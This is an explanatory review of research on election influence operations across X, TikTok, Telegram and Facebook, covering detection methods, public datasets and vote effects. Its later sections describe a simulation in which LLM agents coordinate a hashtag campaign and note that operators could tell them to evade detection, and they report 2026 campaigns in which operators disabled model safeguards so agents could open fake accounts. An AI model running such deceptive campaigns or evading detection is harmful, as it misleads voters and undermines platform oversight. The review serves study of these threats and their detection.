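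The researchers report that the typical post by a coordinated Facebook account got 317 reactions, comments and shares, compared with 89 for other accounts. The coordinated group includes The Young Turks, so some of that gap may just reflect a media company's normal audience. On Telegram, median engagement was 297 for coordinated channels, while more than half of other channels' messages got none. The Telegram measure includes views, however. On X, the difference was small.

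### AI-generated posts

In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (2025), Chen, Ye and colleagues, including Luceri and Ferrara, estimated how much election content on X was AI-generated. They analyzed 24.7 million posts and 2.5 million images from July to September 2024. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each image was AI-generated, and for text they trained a classifier on tweets from the 2020 election and AI-written imitations of them. They classified 12.3% of the images and 1.4% of the texts as AI-generated.

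Both detectors had an F1 of 0.96 on test data that was about half AI-generated. As with bot detectors, false alarms matter more on real data, where the target is rarer. If the text classifier wrongly flagged 1% of human tweets, those mistakes would make up more than two thirds of the 1.4% it flagged. The image figure is less sensitive to false alarms. A detector that caught 96% of AI images and wrongly flagged 4% of the rest would report 12.3% if the true share were about 9%. The image detector could make more errors on X, however, because the team tested it on general web pictures and not on political graphics.

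A small share of accounts posted most of this material. About 10% of the users who shared AI images accounted for 80% of them, and about 3% of those who shared AI text accounted for 80% of it. The team identified 303 "superspreaders" using the h-index, a measure from academic publishing: an account scores 5 if it posted five AI-generated items that each got at least five retweets. Superspreaders were more likely to lean right, pay for X Premium and behave like bots. These findings don't show that the content deceived anyone, since obviously artificial images, such as a candidate riding a lion, would count too.

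### What X recommended

The group also examined how X itself influenced what people saw. About half of the posts in a user's main feed came from accounts the user didn't follow, and *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) investigated which accounts X chose. The team created 120 test accounts in four groups of 30. Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts each followed ten news outlets and four politicians or party accounts from their side, balanced accounts followed a mixture, and neutral accounts followed nobody. The accounts never liked, clicked or replied. From 2 October to 19 November, the team collected 9.8 million posts from the accounts' feeds.

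The researchers gave posts near the top of a feed more weight, because people are more likely to see them. In a typical neutral feed of 500 posts, a post's weight halves about every 58 places. They then compared each recommended account's exposure, E, in partisan feeds with its exposure in balanced ones:

amplification = (E(partisan) + 1) / (E(balanced) + 1) − 1

Here E is the account's weighted number of appearances per 1,000 posts. An account with an E of 5 in left-leaning feeds and 3 in balanced feeds has an amplification of 6/4 − 1, or 50%. X mostly amplified accounts that shared the test account's politics and showed fewer from the other side.

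Among the 20 accounts that X recommended most to the neutral test accounts, right-leaning ones received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13%. Among the top 100, the figures were 31% and 21%. X therefore showed new users more right-leaning than left-leaning accounts, at least during those weeks. It isn't possible to tell from the study whether X favoured the right or whether right-leaning accounts were more popular there. Ye and colleagues also note that their test accounts, unlike real users, did not click or reply.

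### Coordinated accounts on TikTok

Luceri led the group's TikTok study, *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2026). The team analyzed 1.35 million videos that 362,000 users posted from August to October 2024. They linked accounts by signals such as identical hashtag sequences, posting times and near-duplicate videos, then pruned the networks as before.

In August they found 68 accounts with identical hashtag sequences and usernames that began with the same candidate's name. (The researchers withheld the candidates' names.) The videos carried the same watermark, and over a third had AI-generated voiceovers. In September they used the same signal to find another 68 accounts, which posted political clips beside unrelated footage such as chocolate-making, perhaps to make duplicates harder to spot. A separate set of accounts promoted a rival candidate and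 linked to a website that offered a free film in exchange for an email address.

The team's clearest evidence of AI impersonation in 2024 came from a group of 42 accounts that posted motivational speeches in what sounded like a candidate's voice. The team compared 426 of these clips with 3,268 genuine recordings. A voice-analysis model separated the two sets clearly, and human reviewers agreed that much of the speech was synthetic.

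Some of the clusters had little to do with persuading voters. One sold both Republican and Democratic merchandise, another copied stock-market videos, and a third used election keywords to draw viewers to donation appeals for families in Gaza. The researchers also examined a cluster of people who kept replying to political opponents and judged them to be ordinary partisans, and The Young Turks' pages needed the same kind of judgement.

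Results also depended on how strictly the team defined similarity. In the 2025 preprint of *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, which used 793,000 videos, the researchers reported that comparing transcripts didn't work. For the published version, they required two accounts to post identical speech at the same second at least twice, and found several groups. The published paper is not fully consistent about enforcement. In the introduction, the researchers state that TikTok removed only a small fraction of the suspicious accounts, but in the results they report that several entire groups had disappeared.

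### Did the AI threat arrive?

In June 2024, Ferrara had warned of deepfakes, AI-run botnets, personalised propaganda and convincing fake identities. The group's later findings partly match this forecast. Synthetic voices appeared on TikTok and AI images were common on X. But only four accounts in the 34-account network posted AI images, and the network's cloned websites and copied profiles didn't require AI. In these studies, the group documented no botnets run by a language model and no messages tailored to individual voters. It had little chance of finding either, because its detection method relies on repetition and a good language model can word every post differently.

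In *Charting the landscape of nefarious uses of generative artificial intelligence* (2024), the revised version of his forecast, Ferrara concedes that confirmed cases of AI election interference remain few and that "moral panic" may have shaped some of the discussion. *The Meme Is the Message* (2024), a separate study of AI images in the 2024 campaign, cites news reports of AI's surprising lack of impact and links AI-generated images to lower engagement, except for a slight boost when they were memes.

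### Did such campaigns change votes?

The initiative's studies measured posts, links, recommendations and engagement, but not whether anyone changed their mind or vote, which would require data on voters.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, had such data for 2016. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the campaign and counted the posts from Russian accounts that had appeared in each person's feed. 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure. Strong Republicans, who were likely to back Trump anyway, saw about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

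People who saw more Russian posts didn't shift towards Trump, change their views on policy or see the candidates as further apart. The researchers estimated that exposure changed Trump's vote among these users by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78, so a small effect in either direction is possible. Only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If they voted at the same rate as other adults and the posts affected nobody else, even the top of that range would be about 0.16 points across all adults.

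Eady and colleagues caution that their data are observational and cover only Twitter posts. They didn't study Facebook, hacked emails, or whether news of Russian interference damaged trust in elections. Their result also can't show what happened in 2024, when the platforms and tactics were different, but it does make large effects from a network of 34 accounts hard to believe.

Propaganda may also work without persuading anyone. In Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University described their study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents news stories and pays influencers to spread them. They followed eleven false stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and his wife. Each story contained a word that people had almost never used in connection with Zelensky,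 such as "Cartier", so the researchers could compare how often posts on X mentioned him and that word together before and after the story appeared. In the week after its release, a story made up an average of about 8% of all discussion of Zelensky.

Linvill argued that changing what people talk about can matter as much as changing what they believe, partly because politicians may mistake one for the other. This is close to the false consensus Luceri warned of in 2024. However, the 8% figure includes posts that mocked or debunked a story as well as posts from people who believed it, and the researchers chose well-documented stories, which probably spread further than most.

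## What public data has the group released, and what has it been used for?

Ferrara's group has released four collections of election posts, and Luceri helped build a fifth from campaigns that Twitter had attributed to governments. Outside researchers can check the group's findings only if they can get the underlying posts.

*#Election2020* (Chen, Deb and Ferrara, 2020) released the 2020 election tweets; Luceri was not an author. Luceri and Ferrara both worked on the three 2024 collections. *A Public Dataset Tracking Social Media Discourse* (Balasubramanian, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the X collection. *Tracking the 2024 US Presidential Election Chatter on Tiktok* (Pinto, Bickham and colleagues, 2024) describes the TikTok collection, and *Unearthing a Billion Telegram Posts about the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (Blas, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) describes the Telegram collection.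 *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) presents the fifth dataset. Researchers at Indiana University led that work, and Luceri is the paper's only USC author.

| Collection | Dates of the posts | Size | How the researchers collected it | What others can download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2020 | 20 June to 6 September 2020 (first release) | 240 million tweets | Twitter's live stream, filtered by account and keyword | Tweet ID numbers |
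| X, 2024 | May to July 2024 | 22 million posts | A program that searched the X website for keywords | Text and engagement counts, subject to X's policies |
| TikTok, 2024 | 1 November 2023 to 16 October 2024 | 3.1 million videos | TikTok's research interface, searched by keyword | Video ID numbers and transcripts |
| Telegram, 2024 | November 2023 to October 2024 | Over 500 million messages from over 30,000 chats | Keyword search, then links from one chat to the next | Message text, user details and profile pictures |
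| State campaigns | Up to 12 years, depending on the campaign | 26 campaigns, plus 13 million posts by 303,000 control users | Searches for hashtags that the campaigns used | Anonymised text and metadata |

The TikTok figures come from the December 2024 version of *Tracking the 2024 US Presidential Election Chatter on TikTok*. The first release, in July, had 1.8 million videos. The Telegram paper's title mentions a billion posts, but Blas and colleagues count just over half a billion. None of the five collections extends to the 2026 midterms or includes Facebook data.

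### How the search terms shape the data

In the X collection, "Biden" appears 11.1 million times and "Trump" 5.7 million. Balasubramanian and colleagues read these high counts as a sign of how central both men were to the debate. Using the counts to compare attention to the two candidates would partly measure the search terms, because the published keyword list includes "Biden" on its own but "Trump" only in combinations such as "Donald Trump" and "Trump2024". A post that mentioned only "Trump" was collected only if it matched another keyword.

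The 2020 tweets have a similar problem. In Chen, Deb and Ferrara's published sample of keywords, tracking of terms about ballots and postal voting starts on 20 June, but tracking of the candidates' names starts in mid-September, after the first release ends. Until then, most of the tweets the team collected about the candidates were probably included because they tagged a candidate's account. This helps explain why "mail-in voting" and "post office" are among the most common phrases in that release. The team also stopped following most candidates who dropped out. It tracked Kamala Harris's account until December 2019 and resumed in June 2020, so the wider collection, which starts in May 2019, has a six-month gap for the future vice president.

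Telegram has no single public feed to search, so Blas and colleagues used snowball sampling. They searched for chats that matched election keywords, collected every link to another chat, and repeated the process with the chats they found. This method favors widely advertised chats. In the 500 chats with the most incoming links, the word "sol", probably the cryptocurrency Solana, appears 760,000 times and "trump" 226,000 times. Some messages about trading promote coins named after politicians, and about 14% of the messages are in Russian. Blas and colleagues warn users to filter the data before analyzing it.

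Seckin and colleagues found their control users by searching for each campaign's hashtags on the days its accounts had used them. Some of those hashtags were very general. If a campaign used #crypto, the control users might include a spammer running a hundred fake accounts, and flagging the spammer would count as a false positive. The control users also match the campaigns only loosely. In the typical campaign, their posts cover 31% of the campaign's hashtags and 44% of its active dates.

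The labels apply to accounts, not individual posts, so if a government took over a private person's account, the data include that person's old posts as campaign material.

### Lost posts and lost access

Twitter's rules allowed the 2020 team to share only the ID number of each tweet. To get the text, researchers had to send the IDs to Twitter, which did not return deleted tweets or tweets from suspended accounts. Because platforms try to suspend manipulators, the accounts that matter most for this research are among the most likely to be missing.

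TikTok's terms impose the same restriction on videos. The group found in its own TikTok study that several clusters of suspicious accounts had disappeared, so a researcher who starts from the ID numbers today can't rebuild those clusters. The transcripts help, but TikTok supplied them for only about 15% of the videos, and Pinto and colleagues added more using speech-recognition software. TikTok's interface also capped requests at 1,000 a day, with up to 100 videos each, and the July release had no data for 13 days. The summary figures also need some care. The December version has 75% more videos than the July one but fewer shares (120 million against 140 million) and five times as many views, and Pinto and colleagues don't explain either change.

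The ID numbers lost most of their usefulness when Twitter ended free academic access in 2023. Seckin and colleagues call new data collection "prohibitively expensive". For the 2024 X collection, the team avoided the official interface and ran its scraper through several personal accounts, each limited to about 2,300 posts an hour. At that rate, one account would need more than a year of non-stop scraping to collect 22 million posts. The team believes it captured nearly everything visible on the site, but says X's search may not have shown every matching post. Facebook also became harder to study in August 2024, when Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for searching public posts.

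Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) report in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* that Twitter has also withdrawn its own archive of state campaigns. That has made the Indiana collection more valuable since its release, because it includes the posts themselves and users need nothing from X. Seckin and colleagues replaced account names and web addresses with consistent codes. A researcher can therefore see that two accounts shared the same link, which is enough to build a similarity network, but can't see where the link led.

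The Telegram release has much weaker privacy protection. It includes users' details and chats' profile pictures, and some of the chats were private. The team's software sent requests to join the private chats through invitation links that others had posted elsewhere, and it sent no messages in them. Blas and colleagues argue that they deceived nobody, but people in a private chat about politics may not have expected to appear in a public dataset.

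### Who has used the data?

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä probably used the Indiana collection when they looked for coordinated timing and found signs of a sampling artefact. Their data covered 26 campaigns and control users, which matches the collection. If it is the same data, the release has already helped outsiders find a weakness in the evidence for methods like Luceri's.

Pote and colleagues also used the collection, though Pote, Flammini and Menczer had all helped to create it. They studied the apps that accounts used to post, which the collection records but X has since removed from its data. Adding the app to the other traces improved detection slightly but consistently. In a broader set of 43 operations, they found 48 apps with names like "erased138961" in campaigns from 12 countries or regions, and they suggest that different governments rented the same posting service. The names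 could also be labels that Twitter gave to deleted apps, in which case the shared naming pattern would be weak evidence of a shared service. That would not explain why several campaigns used the same app, but the app might have been a popular commercial tool.

There is less evidence that the group's work has influenced policy. Federico Cinus, who co-wrote its study of coordination across platforms, notes on his web page *Media Coverage & Talks* that a 2026 report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre cites the study, but this doesn't show that the Commission relied on the findings. ISI also hosted the 2026 ICWSM, a leading conference on social media research, with Luceri among the hosts. This suggests that the group has standing among researchers, but doesn't show how many of them use its data.

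### A campaign of ten AI agents

The group has also used its 2020 election data to study how future campaigns might run without human staff. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, including Jinyi Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, built a small imitation of Twitter with 50 generative agents, simulated users whose posts and choices come from a large language model. Ten ran a campaign to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real accounts in the 2020 data. Half of the 40 shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them.

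Each agent had a personality, a memory of what it had done, and a feed of recommended posts. In each of 50 rounds, it chose what to do, such as posting, commenting, re-sharing or following someone. The researchers ran three versions:

- **Shared goal:** the campaign agents knew their task but not who else was working on it.
- **Known teammates:** they also knew which accounts were on their side.
- **Group planning:** every five rounds, they also reviewed their results and each proposed three ideas. A separate agent combined these into a list of five strategies for everyone to follow.

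| Average over three runs | Shared goal | Known teammates | Group planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Similarity of campaign agents' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what campaign agents re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary agents' re-shares per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Ordinary agents' comments per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
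| Audience diversity | 0.624 | 0.616 | 0.613 |

Audience diversity is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. A score of 1 means a campaign agent got the same amount of interaction from each member of its audience. The score barely changed, so better coordination brought in more re-shares without making the audience more diverse.

Orlando and colleagues emphasise that telling the agents who their teammates were worked almost as well as letting them plan together. This holds for re-shares within the team, but less so for the campaign's reach. Re-shares by ordinary agents rose by 0.44 per post from the first version to the third, and knowing teammates accounts for about 60% of that rise.

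The first column is more surprising than the differences between columns. Each campaign agent had 9 teammates among the 49 other agents, so an agent that picked accounts at random would re-share teammates about 18% of the time. The campaign agents did so 82% of the time without knowing who their teammates were. The hashtag probably explains much of this. At the start, only campaign agents knew it, so anyone who used it was a teammate. They had also been told to spread it, so re-sharing one another's posts was close to following instructions. The agents did work out tactics for themselves, and Orlando and colleagues describe the coordination as emergent, but people chose the goal, the team and the hashtag.

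Each version was also run only three times, so the researchers sensibly avoid significance tests for the re-share networks. They do report strong significance for the difference in post similarity (0.89 versus 0.90), based on comparing all pairs of posts. But posts from the same run influence each other, so the thousands of pairs are not independent observations.

The audience is a bigger limitation, because a language model told to act as a partisan user may be much easier to recruit than a real person, who scrolls past most posts. More than 80% of the ordinary agents who shared the campaign's politics used or re-shared its hashtag after seeing it in ten posts or fewer. Campaign accounts also made up a fifth of this network, whereas the 34 suspicious accounts in the group's 2024 study of X were about one in 80,000. The simulation can suggest how agents might organise themselves, but it can't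 show how many voters they would reach or persuade.

The results are mildly encouraging for detection, because the campaign agents repeated one another. Their posts scored about 0.9 for similarity, compared with about 0.62 for ordinary agents, and they re-shared the same posts far more often. Luceri's similarity networks are designed to detect these patterns. But nobody told the agents to avoid detection, and a real operator would probably instruct them to.

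### The campaigns reported in 2026

Less than a year later, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, *The New York Times*, 2026) reported that something similar had happened on real platforms. According to US officials and security researchers, operators in Iran, China and Israel had used Chinese AI models that anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics. In most cases, the operators had turned off the safeguards that should have stopped the models from doing this.

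*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the article, reports that investigators traced two Israeli campaigns to private companies and concluded that the Iranian and Chinese ones had state backing. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, posted memes and attacks on the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed them. People with knowledge of the campaigns still called them crude.

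One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, disputes this description. Its co-founder told the *Times* that it was testing how people could misuse AI models in order to improve detection, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). The co-founder said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that its agents' comments had little success in boosting engagement. A US official said the agents had created thousands of accounts themselves. That would be one of the main new features of these campaigns, since people have long been able to buy fake accounts.

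The Iranian agents had a harder task than the simulated ones. Orlando and colleagues gave their agents accounts and an audience, and no moderator tried to remove them, whereas real agents have to get past a platform's checks and then attract followers. The Iranian agents' 80,000 followers suggest that they managed both to some extent, though the count doesn't show how many of the followers were real or were American voters.

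It's also unclear how common such campaigns are. *More sophistication less slop*, an analysis by the US company Two Six Technologies, found that Russian and Chinese operators on X were not widely using AI agents to create new accounts. Between 2024 and 2026, these operators halved their number of posts and reused old accounts. But a company can only count the fake accounts it recognises, and well-disguised agents would be the hardest to recognise. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT and hid behind fake journalists and a think tank. In both, people ran the campaign and used AI as a tool.

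In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the amount and quality of foreign propaganda but considers it an open question whether the propaganda changes public opinion. It is also unclear whether similarity networks would detect the new campaigns that use AI, though this would be easier to settle. Testing it would require a release of the campaign accounts' posts with suitable control users, like the dataset Seckin and colleagues built from Twitter's archive. Meta said in August 2026 that it had found Iranian and Israeli campaigns that used AI, but it gave no details.
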